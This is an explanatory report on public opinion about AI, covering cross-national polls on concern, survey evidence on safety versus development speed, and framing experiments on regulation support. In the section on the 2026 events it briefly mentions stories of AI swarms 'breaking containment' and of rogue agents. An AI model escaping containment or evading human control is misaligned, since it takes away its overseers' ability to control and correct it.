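People's values mattered a good deal to whether they supported government regulation of AI. The researchers' model accounted for about 20% of the variation in that support, but only about 8% without the links from values. Removing the links from expected benefits lowered the figure only to 19%, although expected benefits strongly predicted support for using AI. Being keen on AI and wanting rules for it are therefore largely separate opinions. City dwellers and people with higher incomes tended to be keener on both AI and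 regulation, while conservatives and older people tended to be less keen on both.

The team put the same questions to 425 students finishing an AI course in an online master's program, most of whom worked in technology. The students were more favorable to AI than the public by over a point on a five-point scale, but they supported government regulation almost exactly as much.

This survey used an opt-in sample, and its percentages are out of date because it predates ChatGPT. The relationships it found may have held up better, though the positive link between risk aversion and support for AI has probably changed now that the risks are much better known. Values can help explain why one person worries and another doesn't, but they change too slowly to explain why concern rose 14 points in about a year.

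### News coverage

News reaches people quickly enough to explain a sudden change in opinion. Two studies of news articles found that coverage was mostly friendly to AI. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, 2017) examined 30 years of New York Times articles and found that optimistic coverage outweighed pessimistic coverage throughout, although worries about jobs, ethics and loss of control grew in the later years. *An Industry-Led Debate* (J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute in Oxford, 2018) found that nearly 60% of the AI articles in six British news outlets were about industry products, initiatives or announcements.

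Both analyses end years before concern jumped, so they can't show whether the tone of the news changed in 2023. They suggest that friendly coverage didn't make the public enthusiastic, since only 18% of Americans were more excited than concerned in 2021.

The amount of AI news people encounter also explains little on its own. In a 37-country Pew survey from 2026, more than half of people in Japan, Germany, Singapore, Sweden and several other countries said they had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 48% in the United States, according to the Russian news agency АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026). Concern was highest in Australia, the United States, Brazil and Canada, but of these only Australia had a majority who said they had heard or read a lot.

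### The events of 2026

In September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei called for a slowdown. That month, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems behave as intended, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's September newsletter. Gault writes that Americans had heard for months that AI could end all life on Earth, along with a stream of stories about AI swarms "breaking containment."

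Two September polls seem to disagree about the effect. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll from September 18 to 21, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. Quinnipiac published a follow-up on September 30, also called *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March.

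The two results can both be true because YouGov asked how serious AI's risks are, while Quinnipiac asked how AI would affect respondents' day-to-day lives. A person can find a chatbot useful and still think that future systems might kill everyone. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their lives, and 73% were concerned that it could threaten human survival. Those shares add up to 107%, so at least 7% of respondents must have held both views, and the true share is probably much higher.

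Zaller and Feldman's model of survey answers predicts this pattern, because a question about risks is far more likely to bring stories about rogue agents to mind than a question about daily life. A two-sided question also can't show when people who already expected harm come to expect worse.

Chance could account for some of the difference. Quinnipiac's March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If its September poll was about as precise, the margin for the change between them is about 4.7 points, so the measured fall of two points is compatible with a real rise of nearly three. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, and its result from a single week of heavy news coverage may not last.

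Most of the souring on AI in Quinnipiac's series had happened by March, before the Hugging Face attack and the September warnings, so those events can't have caused it. They seem to have made people take the danger more seriously without changing what they expect from AI in their own lives. If so, people should express less worry about risk in polls once the stories leave the news, while their answers about daily life should stay about the same.

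### Why rich countries worry more

Concern also differs greatly between countries, and the two large surveys of 2026 seem at first to contradict each other. Gallup found more positive than negative feeling about AI in 34 of 37 countries, with the United States, Egypt and the Palestinian territories as the exceptions (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Pew asked its usual question about concern and excitement in 37 countries between February and June, with more than 50,000 respondents according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). In most of those countries, more people were concerned than excited.

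Pew Research Center lets respondents say they are equally concerned and excited about AI, and many do. In its 2025 survey of 25 countries, *How People Around the World View AI*, a median of 42% gave that answer, while 34% were more concerned and 16% were more excited. Those mixed respondents could easily come out as positive in a survey that asks about feelings differently. Hope and worry can also rise together. According to *Public Opinion*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products grew from 55% to 59% between 2024 and 2025, while the share who said those products make them nervous rose to 52%.

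Gallup's averages also include many people with little experience of AI. ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026) reports that a median of 57% had never used it. Gault reports that a median of 43% use it daily, but the two numbers add up to 100, so 43% is almost certainly the share who have ever used it.

In the surveys, worry about AI is more common in rich countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes concern as especially widespread in high-income countries, and the Economics Observatory, a British site where economists explain research, finds the same pattern when it compares attitudes with GDP per person. In Gallup's data, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Ireland and New Zealand rank near the top for worry. Diego-Rosell called this worry "a uniquely Western phenomenon," although he hadn't yet seen results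 for Germany or France.

Some of the gap comes from people who have no opinion yet. In Pew's 2025 survey, people in richer countries had heard more about AI. In 2026, Pew counted Bangladesh among the few countries where more people were excited than concerned, but only 10% there were excited and fewer than 10% were concerned. More than 80% gave the middle answer or none at all, so it would be misleading to call the country optimistic.

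Unrepresentative samples also exaggerate the gap between richer and poorer countries in some polls. Online panels in poorer countries tend to overrepresent people who are young, urban and well educated. Pew's 2025 survey found more concern among older people, women, the less educated and those who use the internet less, so these panels leave out many of the people most likely to worry. Pew still finds the gap even though it interviews people by telephone or in person in most poorer countries, so sampling can't fully explain it.

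Many commentators think jobs explain why views of AI differ between countries. A June poll of 15 countries by the research firm Public First, reported by GZERO Media (2026), found the most negative views of AI's effect on society in the United States and Canada, and the most positive in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil. Rich countries have more of the office jobs that AI threatens, while people in poorer ones often expect it to bring growth. South Korea is an exception, because its people are more likely to be excited than concerned even though 76% expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. That share is tied with Australia's for the highest among the countries Pew surveyed. Fear of job losses may contribute to worry about AI, but it doesn't determine people's overall view.

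Brazil and Israel do not fit explanations based on income. Brazil was among the most hopeful countries in Public First's poll, but 52% of Brazilians told Pew they were more concerned than excited, the same share as in the United States. Israel is rich and leans toward excitement. A YouGov survey of 17 markets found Indonesians and Poles the most "cautious" about AI, but the shares of "concerned" people were highest in France, the United States and Britain, which fits the Western pattern better.

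Diego-Rosell suggests a different reason for the exceptions in Gallup's survey: people who are already anxious may carry that mood into their answers about AI. This is plausible for the Palestinian territories and Egypt, but he says Gallup's data can't separate that mood from feelings about AI itself. For the idea to explain views in rich countries, people there would have to be unusually gloomy in general. Researchers could check this by comparing people's answers about AI with their answers about their country's future.

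Confidence in the people who govern AI is harder to rule out as an explanation. It was the strongest predictor of trust in the KPMG study, and Romanians rated AI safeguards as more adequate than Danes did (4.2 versus 3.7). This confidence is different from trust in the state, since 67% of Danes but only 25% of Romanians tend to trust their parliament. People in countries with strict regulators may expect more of the rules and be more disappointed by them, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

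The closest European evidence covers only Germany. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analyzed telephone interviews with 1,506 people there in June 2023. They built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one answer to another means that the second depends on the first. They repeated the analysis on 2,000 resampled versions of the data and kept the links that recurred often enough. They also ruled out in advance any arrows from opinions about AI to a person's age or politics, so the arrows partly reflect their assumptions.

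In the study's network, Germans' support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate, and on their politics. Whether they had heard of those rules depended mainly on how interested they were in AI and whether they looked for information about it. A survey that asked people in rich and poor countries the same question could show whether opinions of the rulemakers' work also explain why worries about AI differ between those countries.

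## Whether people still choose safety when it costs speed

People can worry about AI and still want their country to build it quickly, so polls about worry don't show what they want governments to do. Pollsters have also asked Americans about the pace of development and what they would give up for safety. Large majorities choose safety when it would only mean slower development. Support looks weaker when it would mean falling behind other countries, and it depends heavily on which alternative the pollster offers.

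### The pace of development

In a February survey, 63% of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In late September, the AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27% thought the pace was about right (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

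The two surveys have matching headline figures but differ on the other answers. AP-NORC's three shares add up to 99%, so almost nobody stayed undecided. The share who were content with the pace or wanted it faster was 14 points higher than in Pew's survey, close to the 16% who told Pew they were not sure. If opinion held steady between the two surveys, most undecided people don't object to the pace when they have to pick an answer.

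How pollsters treat undecided people can explain much of the spread between polls. Excluding them from Pew's results raises the share answering "too quickly" from 63% to 75%. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a figure of 71% from a May 2026 poll by The Economist and YouGov, which is between the two Pew figures. YouGov's use of an opt-in panel may also have contributed to the difference. Timing is a poor explanation, because opinion would have had to rise by May and fall back by September.

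Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports the lowest figure. Half of 1,502 registered voters in a September poll thought AI was moving too fast, 14 points below AP-NORC's result from the same month. Most of the gap probably comes from the wording and the answer options, since it is too large to be chance. Registered voters are older than adults in general, and in AP-NORC's poll people under 30 were more worried about the pace than people over 60, but this probably accounts for only a few points. The sponsor's aims don't explain the gap either. Alex Bores had just launched the organization that paid for the poll, and he had no reason to want a low number, since the AI industry had made him a top target in his failed bid for Congress in New York.

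Estimates of the share who think AI is moving too fast range from half to about three quarters. Estimates of the share who want it to go faster vary much less, with 2% in Pew's poll and 8% in AP-NORC's.

### Rules that slow AI down

Unlike a question about pace alone, a Gallup survey described in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* included both a policy and a tradeoff. Respondents could choose to have the government maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing the rules. The rules were chosen by 80% and speed by 9%, while 11% were unsure.

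Each option in Gallup's question had a drawback, which makes it one of the fairer questions on the subject. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. A large majority for rules is more convincing in a poll with that sponsor than in one sponsored by a group that campaigns for rules.

The wording still favored the rules in two ways. "Maintain" implies that the rules already exist, so choosing them sounds like leaving things as they are. Gallup also combined AI safety with data security, which many people want for reasons unrelated to frontier AI. It didn't ask which rules respondents had in mind.

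In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 86% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows down AI development, and 9% opposed it. Asked which of four positions came closest to their view of what American AI companies should do, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two positions or had no opinion.

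In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% of respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop, so the phrase "even if it slows down AI development", presumably added as a drawback, described a second benefit to them. Gallup's question has the same problem, since most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In both polls, only the minority who are happy with the current speed or want more of it had to choose between safety and speed. The results are good evidence that people want rules and a slower pace, but weak evidence of what they would give up to get them.

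To test whether people would give up speed for safety, a poll has to name something they want and would have to wait for. The Harris poll behind Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) came closer to this, because it mentioned delayed breakthroughs. In that poll, 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if breakthroughs came later, and 23% wanted speed even with mistakes along the way. But "breakthroughs" may mean a cancer drug to one person and a better phone to another. The cautious option was also worded as if going slowly works.

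### When the price is the lead over China

In Gallup's survey, 79% of Americans called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% chose the safety rules, at least 59% must have wanted both. More respondents thought the country was falling behind (22%) than moving ahead (12%), and many may therefore have seen its lead as at risk.

In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach to AI development to manage risks, while about two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Fox News found in May 2026 that voters still ranked safeguards ahead of innovation. The December question mentioned China only as a reason for speed, so voters could choose care and assume that America would stay ahead anyway.

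Swartz reports that Change Research asked 2,299 registered voters in March 2025 about stricter AI rules that would make American companies less competitive, and 2,702 in April 2026 about stricter rules that might cede the lead to China. A majority chose the rules both times. A majority of Republicans did too in 2025, but for 2026 Swartz says only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Mentioning China may have reduced Republican support for the rules, or Republican opinion may have changed over the year.

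The main evidence against a clear preference for safety is a September 2026 Politico poll, quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). In the poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and potentially fall behind, to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead.

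This seriously weakens the claim that the public has already chosen safety. If the majority for safety held no matter how much it slowed AI, it should have been largest in a poll where most people thought human survival might be at stake. The results may differ because Politico asked people to accept a slowdown, while Change Research asked them to accept stricter rules, which voters may expect companies to follow without losing much time. Politico's poll also came out during the public dispute between Trump and the AI companies over slowing down, which may have pushed some of his supporters to his side.

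| Source | What the cautious answer might cost | Chose caution | Chose speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Slower development | 86% | 9% |
| Vigers and Lall | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| Axios | Later breakthroughs | 77% | 23% |
| Balara | A rapid advance to stay ahead of China | about 80% | about 20% |
| Swartz | The lead over China | a majority | a minority |
| Goddard | Falling behind other countries | split | split |

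In these polls, support for safety seems to fall as the sacrifice gets closer to something people value. The comparison can't prove this, because the polls also differ in date, sample and format. For instance, Quinnipiac's 9% is the share who opposed the standards, and they may not all have wanted speed.

AP-NORC asked how important each goal should be to the government, without making people choose between them. According to Fortune, about eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. These results are compatible with Gallup's 79%, because "important" is a lower bar than "very important." Many people would like their country to be ahead in AI without considering it one of the government's main jobs.

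### The AI Policy Institute's forced choices

The AI Policy Institute went further than these pollsters in varying what people could choose instead of rules. Its June 2026 survey offered likely voters three policies, two at a time:

- **No regulation:** developers would face no requirements, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
- **Mandatory standards:** companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including guardrails against bioweapons and loss of human control.
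- **A ban:** building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being," until research proved that they would be safe.

Respondents preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to the ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

The table lists all eight of the survey's results on federal oversight and marks the questions that mentioned speed or slower innovation as an argument against oversight.

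| Oversight option | Alternative | For oversight | Against | Speed mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% | No |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | Yes |
| Formal review before release | Light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | Yes |
| Required review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% | No |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% | No |
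| Mandatory safety tests | Oppose | 71% | 13% | Yes |
| Formal review process | Oppose | 65% | 19% | Yes |
| National security testing | Oppose | 59% | 23% | Yes |

The AI Policy Institute says its central questions present regulation "with the counterargument attached," but its published wording doesn't support this for the 78% result. Voters read about bioweapons and loss of control in the case for standards, but nothing about red tape, delay or faster progress in the case for no regulation.

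But adding the argument about speed seems to make little difference. Support averages about 66% in the five questions that mention it and about 68% in the three that don't. The weak alternative probably did more to produce the 78% than the speed argument did. Support of around two thirds represents the survey better than its highest figure.

The Institute also asked a question outside the eight, about working with other countries on shared safety standards. The arguments it gave against this included that it could slow progress while China developed AI without restrictions, and that foreign governments would gain influence over American companies. Support was 55% and opposition 26%, the weakest result for any proposal the survey asked people to support or oppose. The China argument alone can't explain the lower figure, but the result fits the pattern in the other polls.

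The reliability of these numbers depends partly on the sample, which the Institute bought from Cint Exchange, a marketplace for opt-in panels. Careless answers can't create a majority this large, and in a forced choice they tend to shrink it. If one respondent in ten picked at random among the three answers, including "Not sure," those respondents would account for about 3 of the 8 percentage points for no regulation, and careful respondents would favor standards by about 83% to 5%.

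The survey is less reliable on young people. Among voters aged 18 to 34, 41% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and older. AP-NORC's random panel showed the opposite age pattern on pace, and Pew's June figure for concern among adults under 30 was above 50%. The questions aren't identical, but careless respondents who falsely claimed to be young could explain the gap. The survey's finding that only 50% of young voters prefer required review to voluntary review therefore deserves little weight.

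The Institute cites a 2023 test in defense of its method. It paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and the results matched closely. That is some reassurance about Cint, but YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so a comparison with a random sample would have been a stronger test.

The Institute's support for regulation shows in the survey's design. It made "no regulation" the main alternative and chose which dangers the questions would name. In the published order, the three central choices also came after 15 other questions about AI. These decisions probably raised support for standards and for the ban. They are unlikely to have created the majority, because a Gallup poll whose sponsor focuses on American competitiveness also found support for rules, by 80% to 9%. The size of each margin is therefore much less certain than its direction.

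### Support for stopping

A pause on more powerful AI is popular when people judge it alone. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% of 1,509 adults surveyed that summer favored a temporary pause on developing systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. About 36% of all respondents favored it strongly, while 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure.

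The question began with a statement that some experts had proposed a pause, and included no argument from experts who disagreed. That omission probably raised support. The condition attached to the pause probably did too, because someone who only wants stronger regulations could reasonably say yes.

In a survey that Bryson Gillette conducted for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025, just under two thirds of respondents supported an immediate pause. Although the Institute is a campaigning group, the result is close to Verasight's. The agreement may only mean that both surveys used similarly one-sided questions.

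Support falls sharply when people can choose something milder:

| Source | Proposal to stop | What people could choose instead | Chose to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Temporary pause until stronger rules exist | Oppose the pause | 67% |
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban on more powerful systems | No regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Stop until safety can be evaluated | Slow down, or two other options | 30% |
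| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban on more powerful systems | Mandatory standards | 21% |

The two rows from the AI Policy Institute describe the same ban, so the 42-point difference in support comes from the alternative offered. Support for the ban falls by about two thirds when respondents can choose standards instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly concludes from a September poll that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

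People therefore reject having no rules more firmly than they reject a halt. Having no regulation lost to both standards and a ban, while a ban lost only to standards. Most people seem to see a halt as a fallback they would accept if the only alternative were letting companies do as they like, so opponents of regulation may make a halt more popular if they succeed in blocking moderate rules. The preference for standards also rests on the assumption, which the poll didn't test, that standards would work. People who came to doubt this might move toward a ban or give up on government action altogether.

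### How concrete the costs are

The strongest objection to all these polls is that respondents give up nothing by choosing safety and don't know how much they would have to give up. Pollsters mention slower development, later breakthroughs or a lost lead without saying how many months a review would take, which treatments would be delayed or how falling to second place would affect America. When Pew added possible casualties to its question about war with Iraq in 2003, support fell by 25 points. A drop of that size would reduce support for the rules in Gallup's poll to 55%, and support for national security testing in the AI Policy Institute's poll from 59% to 34%.

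These survey questions are as vague about the benefits of safety as they are about its costs. None of them includes the likelihood of a catastrophe or how much a safety test would reduce the danger. A vivid description of an AI-assisted cyberattack might raise support for oversight as much as a vivid description of a delayed cancer drug would lower it.

The practical consequences of choosing safety are also in dispute. A review might take two weeks or six months, depending on the law, and whether either delay would lose the United States its lead depends on what Chinese developers do in the meantime. A pollster who wrote "two months" into a question would be taking a position on an unsettled dispute, which is a good reason to ask about several possible delays instead of one.

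A pollster could tell randomly chosen groups that a rule would delay new models by different amounts, such as a month or a year, and see at what delay support drops below half. A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. People choose between two proposals that differ at random in features such as who does the testing, how long it takes and whether China is likely to catch up. Suppose independent testing makes a proposal 15 percentage points more likely to win, and a one-year delay makes it 10 points less likely. People would then, on average, accept the delay to get the testing. The result would still be a stated preference, but it would measure safety and speed on the same scale, which a single yes-or-no question can't do.

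Even a question that stated exactly what people would give up for safety wouldn't show what they will do when safety competes with other things they want from government. Gold reports that in the poll for Bores's organization, half of voters said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about.

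## What experiments show about framing

The polls on safety and speed differ in too many ways to show how much the wording matters. A randomized experiment can, because chance decides who reads which text. In the experiments on AI so far, reading a single text has often changed what people believe about the technology but has changed what they want from government much less.

### A politician's statement about AI

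Battiston and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, surveying 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between October 10 and November 4, 2024. They wrote three short statements by an invented politician and randomly assigned each respondent to read one of them or none. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity, new jobs and more creative work, and promised policies to promote automation and AI. In the pessimistic one, he predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and worse conditions, with the gains going to "tech tycoons," and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, he called the effects uncertain, described both possibilities, and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers. Respondents could not continue until they had correctly answered questions about what they had read.

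Respondents then answered whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 64% of the 3,304 people who had read no statement said yes. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, to about 71%, and the balanced one raised it by 4.0 points. The optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points, to about 61%.

These figures adjust for age, education, occupation and other characteristics. In a simpler test without those adjustments, a difference as large as the optimistic statement's would arise by chance about one time in ten, so its effect is the least certain. That effect also came mostly from the United States, where demand for intervention fell by 5.7 points, while in Italy it didn't fall.

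Respondents also wrote two arguments for or against intervention, which a language model sorted by theme. Compared with the control group, the pessimistic statement raised the share who mentioned job losses by 12.1 percentage points, and the optimistic one raised the share who made a pro-market argument by 8.3 points. The statements changed people's reasons more than their positions on intervention, which fits Zaller and Feldman's model of survey answers.

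The statements had the most effect on people who had not already taken the same view. Before the experiment, respondents described in their own words how AI was affecting jobs. The optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention only among people whose descriptions had sounded pessimistic. The pessimistic and balanced statements raised concern about job losses mostly among people whose descriptions had sounded optimistic.

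Lack of knowledge doesn't explain who changed their minds, because the effects were about the same among people who knew little about the technology. Knowledge of both robots and chatbots was low. Only about 12% of people came within five of the number of industrial robots per thousand workers in their country, even though a correct answer could earn a 50-cent bonus. Only 24% got the chatbot question right, but that figure probably understates what people know. Thinking that chatbots copy the human brain is a reasonable mistake, since the neural networks behind them take their name and some of their design from the brain.

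All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, redistribution and education policies. This is odd, and the comprehension questions may explain it. Some people quit the survey when they reached those questions, which the control group didn't have to answer. Those who quit were more often young, poor or less educated. Battiston and colleagues reweighted the sample to correct for this and their main results held, but weighting by age and income can't correct for differences in patience. People willing to reread a speech may also be willing to tick more boxes on a list of nine policies.

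### Which statements reduced willingness to sign

The survey included three Change.org petitions, each repeating the arguments of one statement, and respondents could say they would sign one or none. According to the study's abstract, politicizing AI "reduces engagement in political mobilization." The detailed results show this reduction for two of the three statements. The table gives the change from the control group in percentage points.

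| Statement read | Wants intervention | Would sign any petition | Would sign the optimistic one | Would sign the balanced one | Would sign the pessimistic one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 | −1.3 | +0.6 | −2.3 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 | −3.4 | +1.3 | −1.4 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 | −0.9 | +0.8 | +0.9 |

The optimistic statement made people less likely to sign the pessimistic petition, and the balanced statement made them less likely to sign the optimistic one. The pessimistic statement, which warned about AI, made people want more government action but had no statistically significant effect on signing.

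The balanced statement raised demand for intervention but lowered willingness to act. The drop came mainly from people who had no clear opinion about AI and jobs beforehand. One possible reason is that both the optimistic and the balanced statements suggested AI might turn out well, which would make a petition seem less urgent.

Among people over 65, the pessimistic statement did raise willingness to sign, by 6.7 points. But the study looked at a dozen subgroups, and with that many comparisons a few striking results will appear by chance.

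These results measure what people said they would do. Although 43% said they would sign, only about 3% did. The researchers could count how many people in each group clicked on the link, but they could not match signatures to statements. If a change in willingness turns into signatures at the same 3-to-43 ratio, the balanced statement's 3.5-point drop would lower the share who actually sign by about a quarter of a point.

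The abstract also reports that the statements reduced polarization, which the study measures as four times the share of optimists times the share of pessimists. The score is 1 if half the people are on each side and 0 if one side is empty. Before anyone read a statement, it was 0.331. Relative to the control group, the balanced statement lowered the score by 0.095 and the optimistic one lowered it by 0.037, while the pessimistic one raised it by 0.013.

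Among the people who signed, the index was about half its starting level. But the researchers attribute more than a quarter of that fall to the control group, who had read nothing. Some of the moderation seems to come from the difference between holding an opinion privately and signing for it in public. The index also covers only how people divide among three petitions about technology and jobs, so it provides little evidence on whether voters of different parties are moving apart.

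### Sentences, articles and headlines

Very short texts have had less effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues tested single sentences on 1,936 American adults from a probability panel in March 2020. The "social progress" sentence described AI as a way to make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. The "Pandora's box" sentence described it as a source of dangers that could end humanity. Some people read both sentences and some read neither. Participants also saw pictures of Siri and Alexa, friendly robots, or villains from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, or no picture at all.

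On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.59 among people who read the progress sentence, 2.41 among those who read the Pandora's box sentence, and 2.50 in a control group that read nothing. The gap between the first two groups was larger than chance would usually produce, but neither differed reliably from the control group. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for the power of framing than the gap alone would suggest.

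People who read both sentences averaged 2.55, close to the control group. This is consistent with Chong and Druckman's finding on other issues that opposing arguments cancel out, but the effects were too small to confirm it. The pictures made no difference by themselves but seemed to reinforce a sentence with the same message, since support ranged from 2.70 for the progress sentence with Siri and Alexa to 2.22 for the Pandora's box sentence with the film villains.

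A full article had a larger effect. In May 2024, researchers gave Americans from an opt-in panel a mock news article of just over 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. Both articles covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care, policing and education. A control group of 1,330 people read only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the article about risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points, and the article about benefits raised it by 0.24.

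The article about risks also made people see federal regulation as more important, by 0.21 points, and strengthened the view that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI applications, by 0.31 points. The article about benefits had no detectable effect on either view: its readers liked AI better but still wanted it regulated.

The experiment probably overstates these effects. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they could not apply this check to groups that had no article. No participant read both articles, and the researchers asked for opinions in the same survey that presented the articles.

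Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether headlines about human extinction make people less concerned about AI's immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with their opening lines, about catastrophe, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe raised people's belief that AI could cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. These headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read.

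So people seem to add a new worry about AI to their old ones instead of replacing them. However, the participants came from an opt-in panel, and the experiments took place two years before the Hugging Face attack and the September 2026 warnings. People may well rate catastrophe as more likely now.

The style of a warning seems to matter less than its subject. In an experiment in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, stories about an identifiable victim of AI raised concern slightly more than stories that presented victims as statistics, by 0.06 on the study's measure. Readers apparently found the individual stories more vivid, which would explain the difference.

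### Energy use and bias

An experiment on AI's environmental effects provides the clearest evidence that beliefs change more than policy views. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive text about how AI can save energy (especially in buildings), a negative text comparing AI's energy use with that of whole nations, or nothing. Half the readers of each text saw it attributed to a scientist and half to a journalist, which made almost no difference.

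Respondents then rated their views on scales from −100 to 100. The negative text lowered the belief that AI will help the environment by 29.4 points, and the positive text raised it by 20.5. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies averaged 41.7 in the control group. It rose by 5.4 points after the negative text and fell by 4.2 after the positive one, though the drop could be due to chance. The negative text shifted beliefs about AI and the environment more than five times as much as it shifted support for regulation.

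Support for a policy changed more when the text was directly about it. The positive text raised support for subsidizing AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, probably because it explained how such systems save energy. It also made people more interested in buying AI-enabled thermostats and fridges. The negative text did not reduce that interest, but it lowered people's stated intention to use AI in future by 9.3 points.

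Three of these experiments included questions about both sides of AI and about government action. The table shows their effects as a percentage of the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, this equals the change in percentage points.

| Experiment | What people read | Beliefs about AI's effects | Support for regulation or intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
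| Brodeur and colleagues | AI harms the environment | −15 | +2.7 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI helps the environment | +10 | −2.1 |
| News articles, May 2024 | AI's risks | −13 | +3.5 |
| News articles, May 2024 | AI's benefits | +7 | none detected |
| Battiston and colleagues | Pessimistic statement | not comparable | +6.7 |
| Battiston and colleagues | Optimistic statement | not comparable | −2.6 |

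Warnings raised support for government action somewhat more than reassurance lowered it. The evidence is thin, because the reassuring texts' effects on support for policy are close to what chance could produce. If the pattern is real, advocates of regulation would have an easier time campaigning than their opponents, since reassurance does little to reduce demand for rules.

*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), from the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that tests messages for advocacy groups, includes experiments on messages about bias. The institute published it in May 2026, but the survey experiments ran from July 2022 to March 2023, with 7,867 American adults from opt-in sources. Participants read one of 32 short texts or none. A text describing AI as an amplifier that turns up society's existing biases produced a 3.6-point increase, on a 100-point scale, in agreement that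 biased AI causes harm. Another text, comparing AI's results to an echo of society's biases, produced a 1.8-point increase in agreement that biased content from generative AI does harm. The increase was 6.5 points for a version that added that the powerful control AI.

These numbers are probably too high, because the institute published the effects that support its recommendations. When researchers test 32 texts on several outcomes and report the best results, some of those results rank highest by chance. The published effects also cover only people's understanding of AI. The institute also surveyed people about their support for specific laws, but it doesn't cite those answers as support for its advice.

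### How long the effects last

Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of their respondents in December 2024 and January 2025, about two months after the first survey. They found no remaining difference between the groups in demand for intervention or in support for any specific policy. They point out that a lot had happened in between, including Trump's election and the fall of the German government. They also cite evidence that reminding people of something they already know has a shorter effect than giving them new information.

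The follow-up was too small to show that the effects had vanished completely. If its four groups were of equal size, each had about 750 people, which gives a margin of error of nearly 5 points for the gap between any two of them. The original gap between the optimistic and pessimistic groups was 9.3 points. The follow-up would almost certainly have detected a gap that large, but it could easily have missed one a third of that size.

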